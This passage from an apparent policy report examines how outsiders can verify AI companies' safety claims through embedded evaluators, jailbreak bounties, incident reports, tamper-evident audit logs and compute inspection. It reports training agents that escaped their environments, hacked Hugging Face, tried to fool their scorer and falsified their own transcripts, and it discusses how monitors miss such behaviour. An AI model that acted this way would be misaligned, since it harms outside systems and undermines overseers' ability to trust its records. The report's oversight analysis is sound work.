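These are verifiable claims in the sense of the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, since evidence could count against each of them. One confirmed attempt in the company's logs would refute the claim about internal use. An absence of attempts is harder to interpret, because it depends on how detectable they would be. If models had made five independent attempts, monitors that detect half of all attempts would miss all five about 3% of the time, and monitors that detect one in ten would miss all five about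 59% of the time. Apollo therefore needs a good estimate of detectability before it can conclude much from a log that shows none.

Working claim by claim makes clear what the evaluators will conclude and when they have finished, but they may not look into a danger that none of the claims covers. The letter's broad access is better suited to finding such dangers, and GovAI's list of areas falls between the two. A sensible programme would probably combine a few definite claims with some time for the evaluators to look wherever they like.

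### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the closest thing so far to an embedded evaluation with published results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. That is roughly half a year of one person's work, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size.

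Anthropic did not pay for the study. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments and relies on donations, but AI companies give it access and free tokens (the units in which they sell use of their models). METR used the tokens here mostly for data analysis. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so for now it can risk displeasing a company, though smaller evaluators may not be able to.

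METR's main conclusion was that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relies on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number. Scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects statistical noise in the scores but not METR's choices in its analysis. When METR varied those choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

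When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider could in principle repeat the calculation for the public models, but not for the unreleased ones that raised the estimate.

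METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, but stressed how uncertain this was. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace had exactly doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's added help.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. The two figures could be compatible. If AI did 60% of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and left the other 40% unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 2.2 times as fast.

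METR's team did not fully agree on what the evidence meant. An Associated Press report carried by NDTV mentions internal disagreements and uncertainty. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, most of the METR staff who worked on the project supported the twofold estimate. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the different kinds of evidence together.

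The estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks that a computer can grade, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and makes a poor baseline. It may be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the study and was not confident.

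Access taught the evaluators about the size of the speed-up, which people who follow the field closely had misjudged, or at least estimated differently, from public information alone. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard even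 to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying they protect commercial secrets and keep rivals from going faster. METR conceded that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

The redactions matter most for METR's finding about bottlenecks. Whether Anthropic's progress will speed up further depends heavily on this finding, but METR was unsure of it and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as thezvi points out. Readers therefore can't judge that analysis for themselves. A second group of evaluators could read the full 100 pages under the same duty of confidentiality and publish only whether it agreed. This would reveal nothing new to competitors and would cost far less than a second study.

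Some limits applied before anyone wrote the report. METR described its flow of information as relatively narrow, and Anthropic denied a small number of its requests for data. Confidentiality explains these refusals less well than it explains the redactions, because METR had already agreed to keep secrets. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as legal duties to others, but readers cannot judge them.

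Anthropic does not count the study as part of its September pledge. McCandlish wrote that the work began "well before and is separate from the embedded third-party evaluators" that the company had promised, though he called it a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. METR's terms in this study therefore may not match those of Anthropic's embedding programme, which could be better or worse.

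### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic has chosen METR, the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture for that programme. Amodei had already singled out METR in his essay as a suitable evaluator. SecureBio is an early adopter of AEF-1, a standard for third-party assessments that the open letter cites as an example of good terms.

Accenture is the awkward choice because it has other business with Anthropic. The letter's signatories would exclude an evaluator whose other business with the company is "significant", but whether Accenture's qualifies is open to argument. In Accenture's favour, losing Anthropic as a client would barely affect a firm that large, while a small evaluator might have to lay off staff. Unlike the specialist nonprofits, consulting firms also have plenty of people who know how to examine a company's security controls.

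An evaluator can have a conflict of interest without depending on a client's fees. Accenture would easily pass the financial auditors' test of not relying on one client for too much of its fees. But if it also helps other companies adopt Anthropic's models, a report criticising those models would hurt its own sales, even if Anthropic paid nothing for the assessment. The companies could settle much of the argument by publishing what their other business is worth and keeping the people who do it apart from the evaluators.

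### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had tried embedding on a small scale before it made any pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, researchers from METR and Redwood tested how well the company monitored its internal agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities they found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

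On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo will put a team of six inside the company for four months to assess OpenAI's claims about subversion. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within that run, and it also intends to test the monitoring system again. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, will monitor training runs and help to debug them.

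Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo can see code, data sets, the results of training runs and the model's reasoning where available, and it can send queries to checkpoints. Its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

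In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an unusual rule that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The confirmation step protects OpenAI from a report that repeats office gossip as fact, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. The right to report a refusal weakens that control, since readers who learn that OpenAI declined to confirm five statements will draw some conclusion from it. How strong a conclusion they draw depends on whether Apollo can indicate what the statements were about.

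| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Payment | What the company may redact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Rogue deployments by internal agents | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | METR takes none | Any non-public facts about itself; METR flags only what it judges highly relevant | Public report in May, with no company veto |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | METR takes none; Redwood unclear | Sensitive information; evaluators could not independently disclose this | Broad summary in October |
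| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | None, but free tokens | Any non-public information; METR may disclose this and its importance | Shortened report on 5 November |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Four months | Unclear | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely for being unfavourable | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | The largest RL run; monitoring | Unclear | METR takes none | Confidential information | Findings after redaction |
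| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Unclear | Unclear | Confidential information | Findings after redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | Unclear | Confidential information | Findings as work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Unlike the others' findings, Goodfire's are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a firm that helps to fix a training run is badly placed to judge that run afterwards. Goodfire reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which is some evidence of its independence.

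### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, reports that several safety researchers say the November terms fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

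The rules for Apollo's conversations partly support her claim. OpenAI picks the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Employees with concerns are unlikely to raise them under these rules.

When a company chooses which employees an evaluator can interview, how much this hides depends on how many people know about a problem. Suppose 20 employees know of one, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it in a private interview. An evaluator who interviews all 20 has about an 88% chance of hearing about it, while one who can interview only five has about a 41% chance. Because the company chooses the five, the real chance may be lower, even if managers only mean to pick people who know the subject well.

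OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to people not on the list, and can ask the company for a statement about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

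Mowshowitz accepts that the programme may well satisfy the Accord. He welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI started voluntarily. But he argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI did not mention in the announcement, and he suspects that the company is backing away from that pledge.

The critics have the stronger argument about the wording of the pledge. Employees can talk to colleagues without asking permission and can usually read a team's messages, but OpenAI's assessors can do neither freely. OpenAI could have called the programme a first step towards employee-like access and explained when the rest would follow. The terms are still better than those of the July pilot in at least one respect, because Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, whereas METR and Redwood could not independently reveal that anything had been redacted.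 If OpenAI's next agreements remove the list of approved employees, the suspicion that it is retreating will look too harsh.

### Three dismissals

The dispute escalated when OpenAI fired three safety employees, who said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly, and wrote that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get an employee's access and are not just hired for a specific job.

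Boise State Public Radio's report includes OpenAI's defence of the programme but not its reason for the dismissals. Companies often decline to discuss why they fired someone, partly to protect the person and partly on legal advice, so the lack of an explanation is weak evidence of a bad motive. The three might have lost their jobs for unrelated reasons, although Korbak's role makes retaliation a natural suspicion. They criticised the programme after they were dismissed, when they had grounds for resentment, but this does not make their account of the terms less accurate.

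Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who considers telling an assessor about a problem now has to weigh what happened to a colleague whose job was to help assessors. In the interview example, suppose the dismissals halve each person's willingness to speak, from 10% to 5%. The chance that an evaluator hears about the problem then falls from 88% to about 64% if they interview all 20 people, and from 41% to about 23% if they interview only the approved five.

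The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for protecting evaluators against retaliation and for candid conversations with staff, but not for protecting the staff who have those conversations. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but a worried researcher would first have to work out whether the law covers them and whether an informal talk with an evaluator counts as a report.

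## Bounties, incident reports and audit trails

Most people who come across a flaw in an AI system are outsiders such as customers, academics and hobbyists, who often have little reason to report it and no obvious place to send a report. A bounty offers them money for reporting flaws and a place to send the reports. Incident reports and audit trails deal with failures that have already happened. An incident report is someone's account of a failure, and an audit trail is a record of what a system and its developers did, kept as events happen. All three mainly produce evidence that something went wrong. It is much harder to learn anything from an unclaimed bounty or a year without incident reports.

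### The parts of a bounty

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security holes. To run a similar scheme for the coding assistant described in the earlier sections, the developer would first decide which version of the product is covered and which failures count, such as helping someone break into a computer system. It would then need a severity scale, with a payment for each rank. A trick that works once on one request would rank low, and a method that works on nearly every forbidden request, which researchers call a universal jailbreak, would rank high.

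Disclosure rules determine whether and when the finder of a flaw may publish it. In software security, finders commonly give the company 90 days to fix the flaw first. Finders also need legal protection, or a "safe harbour", because AI companies' terms of use usually forbid the attacks that a bounty invites. Under a safe harbour, the company promises not to sue finders or close their accounts if they follow the rules.

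The developer writes the bounty's rules and usually judges the entries, so it can keep an embarrassing failure out of the results by ruling it out of scope, without saying anything false.

### What some bounties found

In August 2021, Twitter ran an early bounty for finding bias in the program that chose which part of a photo to show in a preview. It released the code so that entrants could experiment on their own computers. Bogdan Kulynych won the $3,500 first prize by altering artificial faces a little at a time and showing that the program favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. Another entrant found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. Twitter had already begun to phase the program out, so it had little to lose from the results. But the bounty was open-ended, and entrants found harms that a fixed list of tests could easily have missed.

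According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could make a guarded prototype answer ten forbidden questions with a single method, called a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to public testing for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four passed all eight levels of the new test, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

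In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of the biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent, and it made a similar offer for GPT-5. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential, so outsiders would learn the result only if OpenAI published it.

### What an unclaimed bounty shows

Suppose each attempt to break a safeguard succeeds with probability p, and n independent attempts all fail. The probability of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 5%. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is roughly 3/n, or 1% after 300 failed attempts.

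Even a 1% success rate per attempt gives an attacker who can try 100 times a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those of real attackers, and neither is usually true in a bounty.

Attackers learn from refusals and try something better, so their success rate can rise with practice, and early failures are weak evidence of the later rate. Attempts by one person also tend to share an idea. If ten people each try 30 variations on one idea and all fail, the 300 attempts may provide little more evidence than ten independent failures, which put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 26%.

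Counting people instead of attempts solves part of this problem, but the samples are small. The failure of all 183 of Anthropic's participants implies an upper bound of about 1.6% on the chance that a person like them finds a universal jailbreak in the time available. In the later public test, the rate was one in 339. The two versions differed, so the comparison is rough, but at that rate a pool of 183 people would find nothing about 58% of the time. A pool of 20 hand-picked hunters provides even weaker evidence, because if one expert in 50 has the necessary skill, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 has it.

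Offering a bounty also doesn't guarantee that people will put in the effort. A bounty hunter who expects a 1% chance of winning $25,000 would earn $250 on average, which would not pay for a day of skilled work. If only the first winner gets the money, the expected reward falls further as more people join. Criminals who could use the method that a bounty hunter finds may have much more to gain from it.

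Secrecy is the biggest problem with treating an unclaimed bounty as evidence of security, because outsiders often don't know how many people tried. A company that says nobody claimed its prize may have had 500 serious entrants or five, and it may have rejected some reports on a technicality. It can also announce only the bounties that nobody won. Publishing the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of rejected reports would solve much of this problem without revealing how any attack worked.

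A successful bounty claim is far easier to interpret than an unclaimed bounty, because one reproducible universal jailbreak refutes the statement that none exists, regardless of who found it or how few people were looking.

### Flaws outside anyone's scope

Bounties cover the problems a company has chosen to ask about. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a more general system for outsiders who find flaws in general-purpose AI, modelled on how security researchers report software vulnerabilities. Researchers would file standardised reports and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that a company could reproduce a flaw and tell good-faith research from an attack. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour. A coordinating body would pass each report to everyone affected.

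The coordinating body matters because flaws in AI models often transfer from one model to another. A request that defeats one company's model may work on several others, and the person who finds it cannot practically tell every developer and every business that has built a product on those models. Paying a bounty gives a company no reason to warn its rivals.

The proposal would not force a company to act on a report. In software security, companies are under pressure to act partly because the finder may publish the flaw after a deadline. That pressure is harder to apply to AI models, because developers often cannot fix a model's behaviour as cleanly as a line of code, and publishing a method that brings out dangerous advice could do harm before anyone has a remedy. A finder could instead withhold the method and publish the existence and severity of the flaw, the date of the report and the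 company's response.

### Why companies report too little

A company that reports its own failure suffers bad publicity, loses contracts and may be sued, while much of the benefit goes to others, who can check for the same weakness. Suppose ten companies each have one incident to report, and each report costs the company that makes it $10 million and saves each of the other nine $3 million. If all ten report, each gains $27 million from the others' reports and loses $10 million on its own, so each is $17 million better off than if none had reported. But a company that stays silent while the others report gains the full $27 million. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, and if they all reason this way, nobody reports.

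One remedy is to make disclosure less risky for companies, for instance through a shared channel that removes the company's name, which fits the call by Brundage and colleagues for "collaborative channels". Another is to require disclosure by law. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but it exempts the reports from public-records requests, so officials learn more than the public does.

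METR voluntarily published an account of its own two security incidents on 31 August, because it thought others would benefit from seeing what such incidents look like. It also said that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no sign of agents hacking third parties. But neither incident seemed serious, so METR risked little by disclosing them, and companies have the most reason to hide serious incidents.

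After several AI agents escaped their test environments, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, The Decoder reported. Ideally, independent researchers would run or at least review these investigations. METR soon had a chance to try this.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

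In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble back to May. Agents in training had begun leaving one another notes in a shared store of software packages that the company ran for them. On 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity and an agent reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked it to ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

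Heavy traffic from the agents knocked the store offline on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI shut down that copy, fixed the vulnerabilities it knew of and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board on 8 July, and by 11 July, two weeks after the alert, they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, saying that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's account is more believable because it admits the decision of 27 June, which reflects badly on the company. But OpenAI detected the suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after the victim had publicly disclosed the breach.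 Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have disclosed the events of May and June if the agents had never harmed an outsider.

### What METR and Redwood could check

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details the terms of their visit. As usual, METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and could ask for data. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

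OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and its reasoning), which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and added 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, covering agents that a simple search linked to the message board. The second method is better because a search for known signs of an attack tends to miss agents that did something nobody had thought to look for. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

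A popular explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the exercises. The investigators read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a cheat. The investigators needed OpenAI's records to learn the agents' reasons because Hugging Face's logs could show only what the agents accessed.

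| Question | What the investigators found | What they could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the board and 700 joined the attack | How much the agents said to one another elsewhere, probably a small share |
| Were the records complete? | The transcripts cover over 90% of the activity on the board | What the missing parts contained |
| Did agents alter the records? | At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries, all small and obvious tests | Whether subtler changes escaped notice |
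| Did OpenAI respond well to early signs? | Outside the agreed scope; they saw one transcript from before 6 July | Whether the company's account of May and June is right |
| Will OpenAI's remedies work? | Outside the agreed scope | Everything |

To check whether their data was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for each author's transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages. The 3/n rule works much better for this kind of check than for a bounty, because the messages were already written and could not change in response to the search. If the investigators had found transcripts for all 100, the share of messages written by agents missing from the data would very probably be below 3%.

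One check on the transcripts came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face says it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access that day. A company falsifying its logs would have to keep them consistent with records it did not control.

The investigation's main weakness is its scope. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six of them close to questions METR had already said such an inquiry should ask. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the exercises had encouraged the misbehaviour. It was a fair question, and the answer was that the impossible tasks had encouraged it. But the agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had handled the incident. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so readers have only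 the company's word on the points most uncomfortable for management.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The private version had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, which paraphrases others. METR wrote that the report discloses any other redactions important to its conclusions. METR stood by its findings, but admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced how it drafted and redacted the report. Air-crash investigators in the United States don't have this problem, because the law gives them access and they don't need an airline's permission to publish.

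Even so, the seven questions were unusually definite. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, later warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was getting ahead of the science, since companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Records can show how many agents joined an attack, but not how likely the next model is to try something worse.

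### Records that an agent can change

Brundage and colleagues wanted audit trails so that a regulator could, for example, trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. An ordinary log may not be enough, because an audit trail has to be complete and a reader has to be able to tell whether anyone has changed it.

The OpenAI transcripts were incomplete because restarts of the agents' virtual computers had wiped some activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also made the record show one command when the computer ran another. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had edited the board, but could not rule it out.

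The investigators also relied on AI to read the evidence, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, such as reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have. Giving a sample of the transcripts to another developer's model, and to people, would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed it.

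In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR in October, Rein (2026) says that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence. In a later case he cites at OpenAI, monitoring flagged an agent's contact with an outside chatbot within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes after that. But records help against a hostile agent only if the agent cannot tamper with them, so Rein argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display them as they protect their most critical security systems.

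A program can expose later changes to a log by attaching to each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so that altering one entry invalidates every fingerprint after it. This does not catch entries that were false from the start, like the falsified commands. To prevent those, the program that writes the log has to run outside the agent's reach and record what the computer actually did. Numbering the entries would also reveal any that are missing.

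Neither measure stops the company itself from altering the log, because it controls the recording program and could recalculate every fingerprint after changing an entry. If it had sent each day's last fingerprint to a regulator or evaluator, it could not do this unnoticed. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the log's contents.

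## Measuring computing power and checking it in hardware

A company that leaves a training run out of its logs still has to carry it out somewhere. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and those chips have serial numbers, fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity. An outsider may therefore be able to establish how much computation a company has done without relying entirely on the company's account.

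Computation is also easy to count. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Laws already use it to set thresholds. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose and that one above 10²⁵ carries systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer whose model crosses the higher EU threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office.

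The count is only a rough guide to danger, since two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do. But a developer can estimate the count before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet.

### Two estimates of the same run

An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act describes two ways of estimating training computation. One calculates it from the model's design. For a typical language model, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³)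 = 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP).

The other estimate multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the utilisation (the share of peak speed the chips actually reach) and the running time. If 16,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second and reach 40% of that, together they do 6.4 × 10¹⁸ per second. They need about 984,000 seconds, or 11.4 days, to reach the same 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

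A developer that wants to understate a run's computing power has to make both estimates agree. If it claimed to have used only 5 trillion tokens, the first formula would give 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer would have to explain why its chips had done three times that much work. Outsiders can sometimes make the second estimate from a model card. For one language model, the Commission used the card's figure of 370,000 chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50% to estimate 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the accuracy of the card.

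Utilisation is the easiest figure to manipulate. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) treats 30% as a reasonable baseline, while the Commission's examples use 50%. For the 16,000 chips over 11.4 days, these give 4.7 × 10²⁴ and 7.9 × 10²⁴. The Commission accepts any method if the developer, in its best judgement, considers the estimate accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ might therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold for systemic risk.

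The rules on what to include matter at least as much. If a model writes 100 sample answers and the developer trains it on the best ten, the Commission wants the developer to count the computation for all 100. If the answers are equally long, generating them takes about 200 operations per parameter per token of answer length, and training on ten takes 60, so a developer that counted only the training would miss about three-quarters of the total. Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one. The last exclusion looks like a gap, because a company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model for internal use, then sell a small model trained on its outputs and report under 10²⁵ for the small one.

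### Catching a run that nobody declared

Both estimates assume that the developer has admitted to the run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to find runs that a company or a country has hidden. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme has five steps:

1. Governments register each advanced AI chip when it leaves the factory and record every later change of owner. Fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023, so this is more practical than it sounds.
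2. At random moments, each chip pauses and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. Its firmware, the low-level software beneath the user's programs, stores a digital fingerprint of the copy, and the developer keeps the copy itself. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, containing its settings, its training data in order, and full copies of the model saved at intervals.
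4. An inspector picks registered chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored fingerprints. The developer has to match each fingerprint to a transcript.
5. The inspector re-runs a few short segments of the training, each from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the result is close to what the developer recorded. Small differences between chips rule out an exact match.

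The re-runs would take place on a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection, so the inspector would never see the developer's data or weights. The same chips could check the run against whatever rule applies, such as a limit on total computation or on the model's score in a dangerous-capability test.

Step 5 is the least certain, because researchers have already defeated early methods of proving that a given model came from given data. The inspector does have an advantage, because the developer must commit to its transcript before it knows which checks the inspector will make. Shavit notes that nuclear inspectors also keep some of their methods secret.

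AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and no simple method distinguishes these from AI training. Until one exists, Shavit would exempt some chips from the logging. The inspector could then vouch only for chips whose owners had agreed to monitoring.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspector needs to find only one chip with a fingerprint that the developer can't explain. If 1% of a company's chips did undeclared work, and inspecting any of them would reveal it, 300 random inspections would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. This holds whether the company owns 100,000 chips or 1.6 million, of which 1% is the 16,000 chips in the example above.

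In practice the inspector would need somewhat more, because a chip may not have recorded anything during the run. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average. A chip that worked on the hidden run for 11.4 days would have about a 68% chance of holding a snapshot from it, so the inspector would need about 440 inspections. Using fewer chips for longer would barely help the developer, because the inspector would return every month and draw a new sample.

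Shavit's estimates show that small training runs are much harder to find in a large stock of chips. The estimates assume chips of the speed used above and a 90% chance of catching a run.

| Size of the hidden run | Inspections a year, if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
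| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

The ten million chips represent the whole world's stock, which an international inspectorate might have to treat as one pool because several companies could each lend a few chips to a forbidden run. With chips three times as fast, catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take some 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per person, that requires a staff of 232, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The staff needed grows roughly in proportion to the world's total computing power, so a stock five times as large would require more than 1,100 people. The agency would still be small, but it would need access to data centres in every relevant country.

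### What a chip can prove about itself

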